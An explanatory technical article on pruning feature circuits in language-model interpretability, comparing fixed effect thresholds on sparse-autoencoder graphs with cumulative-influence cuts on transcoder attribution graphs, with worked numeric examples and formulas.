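# Fixed effect thresholds and cumulative-influence pruning in feature circuit discovery

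## Feature graphs and why they must be pruned

A feature circuit is a graph that explains one behavior of a language model, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. It connects the words of the input to the output through features, which are internal parts of the model that a person can often name. Feature circuits are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Even for a short sentence, the full graph has far too many nodes and edges to read, so researchers prune it by scoring the nodes and edges and deleting most of them. One common pruning rule keeps every node and edge whose effect is above a fixed threshold. Another keeps as many as it takes to reach a fixed share of the total effect.

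### Features, autoencoders and transcoders

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers in two ways. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

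The numbers at any point inside a model are its activations, and each number is a neuron. Neurons are awkward units for explaining a model because most respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (a fixed mixture of neurons) that is active on few inputs and often has a recognizable meaning. For example, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a feature in the small model GPT-2 that responds most strongly to pieces of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

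Researchers find features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features plus an error, the part that the features miss. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters: one for the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and a training penalty kept nearly all of them at zero on any one token. The errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations.

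An SAE's features describe what is present in an activation at one point in the model, but not the computation that leads from that point to the next. This matters most at the MLPs. A feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a link measured on one sentence may not hold on another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment that finds that a Polish-surname feature before the MLP drives some feature after it. Researchers would still not know whether an English surname would also drive the later feature, or whether the Polish surname has no such effect in some sentences.

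A transcoder gets around this by replacing the MLP with a layer of sparse features that predicts the MLP's output from its input. The connection between two transcoder features at the same token is then the product of a weight that is the same for every input and the earlier feature's activation on the current input. Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

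A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, prefer CLTs because they shorten the graph. Models often amplify the same information over many layers, and per-layer transcoders then produce a separate feature at each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" the per-layer graph had a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. If the original model does compute its answer through that chain, however, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism, even though it is easier to read.

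Circuits may not need learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring them at the MLP's output. Measuring them inside the MLP, just after the nonlinearity, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better scoring method as well, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's subject-verb agreement behavior, which is about as few units as SAE features needed. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error. These results weaken the argument that small circuits require features, but they have little bearing on the need for pruning, since the 200 neurons are the ones that remained after pruning.

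### Nodes, edges and error nodes

A node in a feature graph is normally a feature at one token position, so a feature active on two tokens gives two nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs attribution graphs and also include a node for each input token, nodes for the logits of likely next tokens, and error nodes. Marks and colleagues use SAE features and SAE errors as nodes, and they explain a metric (a single number computed from the output) instead of logits.

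Error nodes hold whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Without them, the graph would describe a different model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest CLT and added no correction, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence. Adding the errors back makes the two models agree exactly on the prompt under study. However, nobody can interpret an error node, and in an attribution graph it has no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. Marks and colleagues do compute edges into their error nodes, which lets paths continue through them.

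This matters more for some prompts than others. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to its source. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are too common for them to follow the important circuits.

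An edge represents the direct effect of one node on another, with no third node in between. In an attribution graph, its weight is the amount that the source adds to the target's input. To make this amount exact, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their values on the prompt. The direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is then linear, and the weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its activation before the activation function applies. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a direct effect may pass through the residual stream alone or through attention as well, so it can still cross from one token to another. But because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph cannot show why attention linked those two tokens. Newer graphs from the research group OpenMOSS, available on the interpretability platform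 Neuronpedia, add a separate type of node for attention.

### Patching, ablation and total effects

An edge covers only one step, so to learn how much a node matters to the output, researchers change its value and rerun the model. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their metric is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is", which should be low for the singular subject and high for the plural. The example goes back to *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), which switched subjects between singular and plural in sentences given to GPT-2. In the simplest sentences, the switch changed the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 5,000, depending on model size, so something inside the model must carry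 the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

Patching tests whether a particular node affects the metric. The researcher runs the model on "The teacher" but sets one feature to the value it has on "The teachers", then recomputes everything downstream. The metric moves toward "are" if the feature marks plural nouns, but it should hardly move if the feature marks words about schools, because such a feature has much the same value on both inputs.

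Ablation needs only one input. The researcher runs the model on "The teachers" and sets the feature to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over many sentences (mean ablation). The metric falls if the feature was helping to produce "are". Zero ablation is simpler, but Arora and colleagues point out that it can push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. Averaging over singular and plural subjects keeps the feature at a typical level while removing its information about whether this subject is singular or plural.

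Either way, the change in the metric is the node's total effect, which includes every path from the node to the output. Suppose a plural-noun feature raises the metric by 2 units, 0.5 through its own edge to the output and 1.5 by activating a later feature that promotes plural verbs. Its direct effect is 0.5 and its total effect is 2. The difference can be larger for features in early layers, many of which affect the output mainly through later features. Paths can also cancel. A feature that adds 1 unit through one path and subtracts 1 through another has a total effect of zero, even though neither edge is weak.

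Papers use different names for these effects. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use "total effect" as above in *circuit-tracer*. Marks and colleagues call the same kind of quantity an indirect effect, because the change in the subject reaches the verb through the node. Finlayson and colleagues reserve "total effect" for the result of changing the subject itself.

Measuring total effects this way requires a separate run of the model for each node. Hanna and colleagues note that this takes a lot of compute even for small models, so most methods use gradients to estimate the effects of many nodes at once.

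### How large the graphs are

Even sparsely active features can produce large graphs. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. Their CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active. At that rate, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes and 2.8 million pairs of them. Effects only run forward through the layers and the text, so not every pair can have an edge, but Ameisen and colleagues report that edges can reach the millions even on short prompts.

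SAE graphs are no smaller. The averages Marks and colleagues list for their 19 SAEs add up to about 1,860 active features per token, even though their model is thousands of times smaller than today's large ones. At that rate, the six words "The athlete that the managers like" would give roughly 11,000 feature nodes.

The number of nodes grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and the number of possible edges grows with its square, so memory becomes a limit before running time does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes only the 7,500 most influential features in its graphs because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. A full table of direct effects between 7,500 features has more than 56 million cells. Some of the selection therefore happens before there is a complete graph to prune.

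With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Most of the edges are lost because removing 90% of the nodes also removes about 99% of the possible connections. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, merging positions and pruning reduce graphs for image features from about 1.8 million edges to about 20,700. That is still a lot to read, so in practice researchers group similar features by hand and study only part of what is left.

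Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training sparser features, which leaves less to prune. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2, judging each graph by its replacement score, the share of influence from input tokens to output logits that travels only through retained features. For a given final size, neither approach did best alone. They estimate that the transcoder should have 5 to 10 times as many active features as the researcher wants in the final graph, and that pruning should remove the rest.

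### The score and the cut

Pruning involves two choices that are easily confused: the score, a number meant to reflect the importance of each node or edge, and the cut, the rule for deciding from the scores which nodes and edges to keep.

The score and the cut can each change without the other. Arora and colleagues tried two gradient-based scores with the same cut, always taking the highest-scoring nodes up to a given number. In almost every setting, one of the scores gave circuits that reproduced the model's behavior better at the same size. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes its edge weights from attribution graphs but changes the cut. It deletes every edge whose weight is below a fixed size, rather than using the usual cut by share of influence.

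Marks and colleagues use a fixed effect threshold, which keeps a node or edge if its estimated effect on the metric, in either direction, is larger than a set amount. Ameisen and colleagues use a cumulative threshold, which ranks nodes or edges by their influence on the output logits and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they make up a set share of the total. The two methods also compute their scores differently, and the first builds on SAEs while the second builds on transcoders, so if they produce different graphs for the same sentence, the threshold may not be the reason.

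## Cutting at a fixed effect size

Marks and colleagues use a node threshold, T_N, and an edge threshold, T_E. They record the model's activations, use gradients to estimate each node's effect on the metric, and keep the nodes whose estimated effect is larger than T_N. They then score the edges between those nodes and keep the ones that score above T_E.

Marks and colleagues demonstrate the method on sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. The model should predict "has" after "The girl that the teacher sees" and "have" after "The girls that the teacher sees", even though the nearest noun, "teacher", is singular in both. The metric is log P(have) − log P(has).

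### Adding the features to the model

A language model does not compute SAE features when it runs, so the features first have to become part of its computation. Wherever there is an SAE, Marks and colleagues replace the activation x with

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, v_i is the feature's direction, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the SAE's error. The right-hand side equals x exactly, so the model's output stays the same. Each feature and each error is now a variable, so ordinary machine learning software can compute its gradient, which is how fast the metric changes as the variable does.

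The error is defined as x minus the SAE's reconstruction. When a feature's activation changes, the reconstruction and the error change by equal and opposite amounts, so x stays the same and every feature gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant when they compute feature gradients. On its own, this would distort the gradients of earlier layers, so they also pass the gradient at x straight back to those layers, as if the SAE were not there.

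### Estimating the effect of a node

The score for a node a is its indirect effect on the metric m:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

In the example, x_clean is the sentence with "girl" and a_patch is the node's value on the sentence with "girls". The "do" means patching the node to that value. If this moves the metric from −2.0 to −1.7, the indirect effect is 0.3.

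Attribution patching estimates this number from the gradient:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose a plural-noun feature is 0 on "girl" and 3 on "girls", and the metric rises by 0.05 for each unit of the feature. The estimated effect is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. Scoring every node in the graph takes two forward passes, for the activations on both sentences, and one backward pass, for the gradients. An error node is a vector, but the formula uses a dot product, so it also gets a single score.

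Attribution patching is limited because it uses only the slope at the starting point. Suppose a later feature stays off until the plural-noun feature passes 1, and above that point each further unit raises the metric by 0.1. Raising the plural-noun feature from 0 to 4 then raises the metric by 0.3. But the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope at several points between the two values:

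$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In the example, these steps evaluate the slope at 4, 3.6, 3.2 and so on down to 0.4. Eight of the ten values are above 1, so the average slope is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.32, close to the true 0.3. With T_N = 0.1, integrated gradients would keep this node, but attribution patching would drop it.

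The scale of the score matters just as much for a fixed threshold. In an earlier version of the paper by Marks and colleagues, the formula is missing the 1/N. This is probably a misprint, because a threshold of 0.1 gives the same 86-node circuit in both versions. But anyone who followed the formula as printed would get scores ten times too large and keep far more nodes at the same threshold.

Integrated gradients is also slower. Nodes that do not affect each other can share a backward pass, but a node and anything downstream of it cannot, so the computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues use it anyway because attribution patching underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Arora and colleagues instead use RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones during that pass, for example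 by holding the attention pattern fixed.

Sometimes there is only one input and nothing to compare it with. Marks and colleagues then use zero ablation:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a;x) = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

The gradient formulas are the same except that a_patch is replaced by 0. For these cases the metric is usually −log P of the correct token, so a positive effect means removing the feature makes the correct token less likely.

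Whether the method uses a pair of inputs or a single input affects which features can have a nonzero score. A feature with the same value on "girl" and "girls" has a_patch − a_clean = 0, so its score is zero however much the model depends on it. This might be true of a feature that marks that a verb should come next, which zero ablation would give a nonzero score. Using a pair therefore finds the features that make the model predict "have" rather than "has", while zero ablation finds everything that supports the prediction.

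### Keeping the nodes above the threshold

Researchers average each node's score over the examples and keep the node if the absolute value of the average is above T_N. Because of the absolute value, the circuit also includes nodes that push the model toward the wrong verb. Whether a node stays depends only on its own score, so lowering the threshold can only add nodes.

For the relative-clause sentences, a threshold of 0.1 gave a circuit for Pythia-70M with two pathways. Both begin with features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. In one pathway, these features promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, some features detect the start of the relative clause at "that" and others detect its end. Attention carries the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where the model has to predict the verb. A final group of features at that word promotes either singular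 or plural verbs.

Marks and colleagues found much the same two pathways in Gemma-2-2B, along with a type of feature they did not report in Pythia. These features track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural. One of them is active throughout a plural noun phrase, including its relative clause, except on singular nouns inside that clause. It therefore carries the subject's number across the words between the subject and its verb.

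The circuit includes features that detect the relative clause, even though both sentences contain the same clause. A feature with identical values in the two sentences would score zero and be left out, so these features must also respond at least slightly to the subject's number. Any feature that detects the clause equally in both sentences is missing from the circuit, even if the second pathway depends on it.

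A node can also have a high score without explaining anything. Marks and colleagues found features in Gemma that are active mainly on the special token at the start of a text. These features can have large effects on the output, but the researchers could not interpret them and left them out when labeling the circuit.

Error nodes cause a different problem. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research training program, points out that a worse SAE leaves more information in its error. That information enters the circuit as one high-scoring node instead of many features, so a worse SAE can produce a smaller circuit that seems to explain the output just as well.

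The same report criticizes fixed thresholds because they score each node separately. Suppose either of two features is enough for the model to predict the right token. Setting only one to zero changes nothing, so both score zero and the threshold removes both, even though setting both to zero would ruin the prediction.

An alternative to thresholding is to train a mask that selects a set of features together. In Gemma 9B, such a mask matched the model's behavior with fewer features than thresholding on integrated gradients. The gap was large when the model had to predict the result of looking up a key in a Python dictionary, where thresholding never recovered more than half of the model's performance. It was much smaller for agreement across a relative clause. The comparison favors the mask somewhat, because the mask was trained to match the same metric used to judge the circuits. Thresholding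 sometimes did slightly better on a test of how much the model loses without the circuit.

### Scoring the edges

The score of an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d measures how much u affects the metric by acting directly on d. It is a product of three factors:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

From right to left, the factors are how much u changes between the two sentences, how much d changes per unit of u, and how much the metric changes per unit of d. Suppose a plural-noun feature u rises by 3, each unit of u raises a verb-form feature d by 0.2, and each unit of d raises the metric by 0.05. The edge's score is 3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03, so a T_E of 0.01 keeps it.

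The middle factor should include only the direct influence of u on d. This is a problem for edges from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the next. Some of the influence travels straight along the stream, but some goes through the attention and MLP features in between, and those routes already have edges of their own. In the earlier version of the paper, Marks and colleagues subtract them, with k standing for each node in between:

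$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \left(\nabla_u d - \sum_k \nabla_k d \,\nabla_u k\right)(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

For example, suppose each unit of u raises d by 0.9 in total. Each unit of u also raises an MLP feature by 0.4, and each unit of that feature raises d by 0.5, so this path accounts for 0.2 of the total. If a path through an attention feature accounts for another 0.1, the direct influence is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6. Without the subtraction, the graph would count the other 0.3 twice, once in the direct edge and once in the edges through the MLP and attention features.

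In the final version, Marks and colleagues compute the direct influence by holding every intermediate node constant while they take the gradient. For Pythia, this gives the same answer as subtracting ordinary gradients, because attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer. In Gemma 2, the MLP runs after attention and takes in its output, so a path can go through both. Subtracting ordinary gradients would remove that path twice, which holding the nodes constant avoids.

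Edges into error nodes take more computation, because an error has as many dimensions as the activation itself. Computing its gradients directly would take one backward pass per dimension. Marks and colleagues reduce this to two passes by first computing how the metric depends on the error, then treating the result as fixed and working back from the error to the earlier nodes.

Edge scores are in the same units as node scores, and by the chain rule, the scores of a node's outgoing edges add up to its attribution-patching score. T_E therefore has to be smaller than T_N. A node can still pass the node threshold and lose all its outgoing edges. If a node has an effect of 0.12 spread evenly over 20 edges, each edge scores only 0.006, so the node passes a T_N of 0.1 but all the edges fail a T_E of 0.01. Conversely, the node threshold removes a node whose strong edges cancel before those edges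 are considered.

### What a threshold of 0.1 means

T_N has the same units as the metric. When the metric is a difference of natural log probabilities, a threshold of 0.1 means 0.1 nats. A node with an effect of exactly 0.1 multiplies the odds of "have" against "has" by about 1.11. If these are the only two options and start out equally likely, the probability of "have" rises from 50% to 52.5%. The threshold means the same thing when the metric is the difference between the two verbs' logits. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a model's preference for one token over another as meaningfully strong only if the logits differ by more than 1, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

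A threshold of 0.1 means something different under another metric. With −log P of the correct token, an effect of 0.1 lowers that token's probability by about 10% of its value, for example from 50% to 45%. With a difference in probabilities, 0.1 means ten percentage points. The node that raised "have" from 50% to 52.5% would change that difference by 0.05 and fall below the threshold.

How strict the threshold is also depends on the size of the whole effect. In the simplest sentences that Finlayson and colleagues gave GPT-2, the whole effect was about 7 to 8.5 nats. A threshold of 0.1 is a little over 1% of that, but it would be 20% of a whole effect of 0.5 nats. A node responsible for a tenth of the behavior would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

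### Published thresholds

Marks and colleagues did not use one threshold throughout. The table lists the settings for the circuits in their paper.

| Behavior | Model | T_N | T_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a relative clause | Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Simple agreement | Pythia-70M | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Agreement within a relative clause | Pythia-70M | 0.2 | 0.02 |
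| Classifying professions from biographies | Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Continuing number sequences | Pythia-70M | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Predicting "to" before an infinitive | Pythia-70M | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | Gemma-2-2B | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| The other three types of agreement | Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | 0.05 |

They chose these values by hand, aiming for circuits small enough to label but large enough to show every type of feature involved. For the relative-clause circuits, they adjusted the node threshold until the circuit was small but its faithfulness was still above 0.2, which probably explains why the threshold for Gemma is as precise as 0.073. So the thresholds mostly reflect how many nodes a person can label, and the method has no general standard for when an effect is large enough to matter.

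The edge thresholds also follow a convention, with T_E set to about a tenth of T_N in every circuit except the one for "to", where it is 1/250 of T_N. In that circuit, one mechanism predicts "to" straight after words such as "excited", and another predicts it after an object, as in "They asked us to". A T_E of 0.025, a tenth of the circuit's T_N, would have removed every edge that scores between 0.001 and 0.025.

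Some of the variation comes from the data. The agreement sentences all have the same structure, so researchers can score a feature separately at each position. The biographies, number sequences and "to" examples do not share a structure, so Marks and colleagues sum a feature's effects across the whole text. Summing can make the score larger, so the thresholds of 0.4 for number sequences and 0.1 for agreement are not quite on the same scale, even apart from the difference in metric.

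Changing the threshold also makes circuits harder to compare. Marks and colleagues report that the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features, and that both have less in common with the other two agreement circuits. In Pythia, the two similar circuits have the same threshold, while the threshold for the other two is twice as high. A feature with an effect of 0.15 in all four tasks would appear in the first two circuits and be missing from the others. The difference between the two pairs is probably real, because Finlayson and colleagues saw a similar pattern using another method, but the overlap between circuits is a poor measure of its size. In Gemma, even the two similar circuits have very different thresholds, 0.073 and 0.5.

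A hand-picked threshold can still work well for a particular purpose. Marks and colleagues trained a profession classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They inspected the 67 features in its Pythia circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 54.0% for gender, close to chance, and rose from 61.9% to 88.5% for profession. The threshold of 0.1 therefore kept most of the features that mattered for gender. The researchers could not have known this from the threshold alone, since they never inspected the features below it.

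One way to avoid choosing an edge threshold is to train a model of the computation in which most features are not connected. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a LessWrong post, favors this approach because two features are then either connected or not. However, the graph may still be too large to read, and training has to determine how sparse the connections are.

### Fixed cuts on other kinds of graph

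A fixed threshold can be used with or without SAEs. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning (2025)* uses SAEs and a threshold on indirect effects to study how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Arora and colleagues apply the same kind of threshold to neurons, raising or lowering it to get circuits of different sizes.

Tan and colleagues study why a model picks a wrong token over a right one. Each node in their graph is the model's whole internal state at one layer and token, rather than an SAE or transcoder feature. These simpler nodes make it practical to study long inputs, which average more than 12,000 tokens in one of their benchmarks, but they reveal much less about the computation than features do. The method starts with the difference between the two tokens' logits, works backward to divide it among the nodes, and drops nodes whose share is below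 a fixed size. They only study cases where the logit difference is above 1, so they never apply the fixed cutoff to a very small total.

The threshold can also apply to a feature's effect on later features instead of its effect on the output. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy (2026)* switches off one SAE feature at a time in a biological model and measures the change in later features. It keeps an edge if the change is consistent and its Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations, is above 0.5. Cohen's d puts features with different ranges on a common scale, but an edge can pass even if the later feature has no effect on the output. The cutoff also leaves a large graph, with 1,393,850 edges from the 4,065 features traced in one layer, an average of 343 per feature.

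The fixed cut in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies to the edge weights of a transcoder graph. The weight from feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection between the two features on that input. The paper gives no value for the cutoff on the size of A, which it calls ε. Such weights are exact within an attribution graph, as Hanna and colleagues point out, while gradient methods for SAE circuits only estimate the importance of an edge.

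But A measures how much s adds to the input of t, while T_E applies to how much the edge changes the metric. Suppose one edge adds 5 units to a feature, and each unit of that feature changes the metric by 0.001. Another edge adds only 0.2 units, but to a feature that changes the metric by 0.2 per unit. Their effects on the metric are 0.005 and 0.04. If ε is 1, the edge-weight threshold keeps the first edge and removes the second, while a T_E of 0.01 does the reverse. An edge with a large weight can therefore lead to a feature that barely affects the metric, which may be why an edge-weight threshold works better for removing negligible edges than for choosing important ones. In the vision-language study, the researchers also set cumulative influence thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, so the graphs do not depend on edge weight alone.

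## Keeping a fixed share of influence

Ameisen and colleagues apply their cumulative threshold twice. They first keep enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80% of all influence on the output, then enough of the strongest edges between those nodes to account for 98% of those edges' total influence. The method needs only one prompt, with no second sentence for comparison. It also doesn't require choosing a metric, because the output is the set of likely next tokens.

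### From edge weights to shares

The scores start from the edge weights of the attribution graph. For two features in a cross-layer transcoder, the weight from s to t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of s. The decoder vector W_dec is what s adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and the encoder vector W_enc is the direction in the residual stream that activates t. The matrix J describes how a change at one layer and token affects another, either directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. J is fixed for a given prompt because the researchers freeze the attention patterns, normalization factors and MLP outputs. The sum runs over every layer that s writes to before t, so with a per-layer transcoder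 it has one term.

Everything after a_s is the virtual weight, the strength of the connection per unit of activation. Suppose a plural-noun feature on "girls" has an activation of 3. One attention head links "girls" to the last word with an attention weight of 0.5, and what it passes on has a dot product of 0.8 with the target's encoder vector. The virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the edge weight is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If other heads or the residual stream also connect the two features, their contributions are added to these totals.

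To turn weights into shares, the algorithm takes absolute values and divides each node's incoming weights by their sum:

$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u \to t}|}$$

A feature with incoming weights of 4, 1 and −3 has an activation of 2 before its activation function applies. The absolute values add up to 8, so the shares are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. The source that lowers the activation gets three times the share of the weaker source that raises it. Using absolute values makes sense for finding everything that affects a feature, but the resulting shares do not show whether a source raises or lowers the target.

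The shares also don't reflect how strongly the target is active, because each node's input shares add up to 1. The target's activation matters one step later, as part of the weight of each edge leaving the target. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so they have no shares.

### Adding up the paths

A feature can affect the output through many paths. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If a logit gets 0.5 of its input from feature B, and B gets 0.4 of its input from feature A, the path from A through B has a strength of 0.2. If A also has a direct edge to the logit with a share of 0.1, its total influence on the logit is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

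Matrix multiplication does this for all nodes at once. The matrix Â holds the paths of one step, Â² the sums over all paths of two steps, and so on. Edges only run forward, so no path can be longer than the number of nodes n, and every power above Âⁿ is zero. The sum over all lengths is therefore finite:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \dots + \hat{A}^n = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Multiplying the sum by I − Â cancels every term except the first, Â. The sum is therefore (I − Â)⁻¹Â, which equals (I − Â)⁻¹ − I, as the formula states. This lets a computer invert one matrix instead of following the paths one by one.

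An entry B_{j,i} is the influence of node i on node j. The score of a node is its influence on each logit j, weighted by the probability p_j that the model gives to that token:

$$\text{influence}(i) = \sum_{j} p_j\, B_{j,i}$$

The pseudocode in Ameisen and colleagues' paper has an error at this step. It multiplies B by the logit probabilities, when it should use the transpose of B. As written, it computes how much the logits influence the other nodes. Nothing comes after the logits, so every node would score zero.

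Influence is easier to picture as a random walk backward from the output. The walk starts at a logit and moves at each step to one of the current node's inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share, until it reaches a token or an error node. For a single logit with weight 1, a node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it.

### Cutting the nodes

The algorithm sorts the nodes from most to least influential, adds up their scores in that order, and divides each running sum by the total score. It keeps the nodes for which this share is at most 0.8.

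Whether a node is kept therefore depends on the other nodes' scores as well as its own, whereas under a fixed threshold it depends only on its own. A feature with an influence of 0.01 might stay in a graph where influence is spread across thousands of weaker features, but be pruned from one where a few strong features already account for 80% of the total.

Error nodes are ranked together with the other nodes. A transcoder that reconstructs an MLP poorly leaves large error nodes, which can take up part of the 80% without explaining any of the MLP's computation.

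Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret, much as Marks and colleagues chose T_N. Unlike T_N, a share has no units, so the same 0.8 can apply to every prompt without adjustment.

### What 80% is a share of

Ameisen and colleagues write that the default settings reduce the explained behavior by only 20%. In their appendix, they more cautiously describe the thresholds as "very roughly speaking" the share of influence on the logits that pruning loses.

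Take a single logit j with weight 1. The total influence is the sum of all the scores:

$$\sum_i B_{j,i} = \sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_i \left(\hat{A}^k\right)_{j,i} = \sum_{k \ge 1} P(L \ge k) = E[L]$$

L is the number of steps in the backward walk. The inner sum adds the probabilities of every node the walk could be at after k steps, so it equals the probability that the walk lasts at least k steps. Adding these probabilities over all k gives the average of L. The total influence is therefore the average length of a backward walk from the logit to a token or error node. With several logits, it is the sum of the average walk lengths from each logit, each multiplied by that logit's probability.

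A walk that passes through five nodes adds to the scores of all five, so the scores do not sum to 1 as they would if they divided up the logit. The 80% is a share of these visits to nodes.

A small graph shows how far the two can differ. In it, a logit gets 55% of its input from feature B and the other 45% directly from an error node. B gets all its input from feature A, which gets all its input from a token.

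| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Feature B | 0.55 | 26% |
| Feature A | 0.55 | 52% |
| Token | 0.55 | 79% |
| Error node | 0.45 | 100% |

The total influence is 2.1, which is the average path length (0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 1). A threshold of 0.8 keeps the token and the two features and drops the error node. The pruned graph retains 79% of the influence but only 55% of the logit's input.

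Long paths count for more because they have more nodes. The graph can therefore keep less than 80% of the logit's input if the strong path is longer than the weak one, and more than 80% if it is shorter.

The choice of transcoder also affects the total. Every feature in a chain adds to it, so when a per-layer graph repeats the same information over several layers, as on the Copenhagen prompt, that information gets a larger share than it would in a cross-layer graph. Large errors reduce the total, because walks stop when they reach an error node. A threshold of 0.8 therefore does not keep the same amount of the model's computation in every graph.

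### Cutting the edges

After the node cut, the algorithm builds a new matrix from the surviving nodes and their original edge weights. It takes absolute values and normalizes again, so each node's remaining inputs add up to 1. It then recomputes the influence of every node and scores each edge as

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = \hat{A}_{t,s} \times \text{influence}(t)$$

In the backward walk, this is the probability of passing along the edge from t to s. Logits have no outgoing edges and so no influence of their own, which would give every edge into a logit a score of zero. The algorithm therefore sets each logit's influence to its probability.

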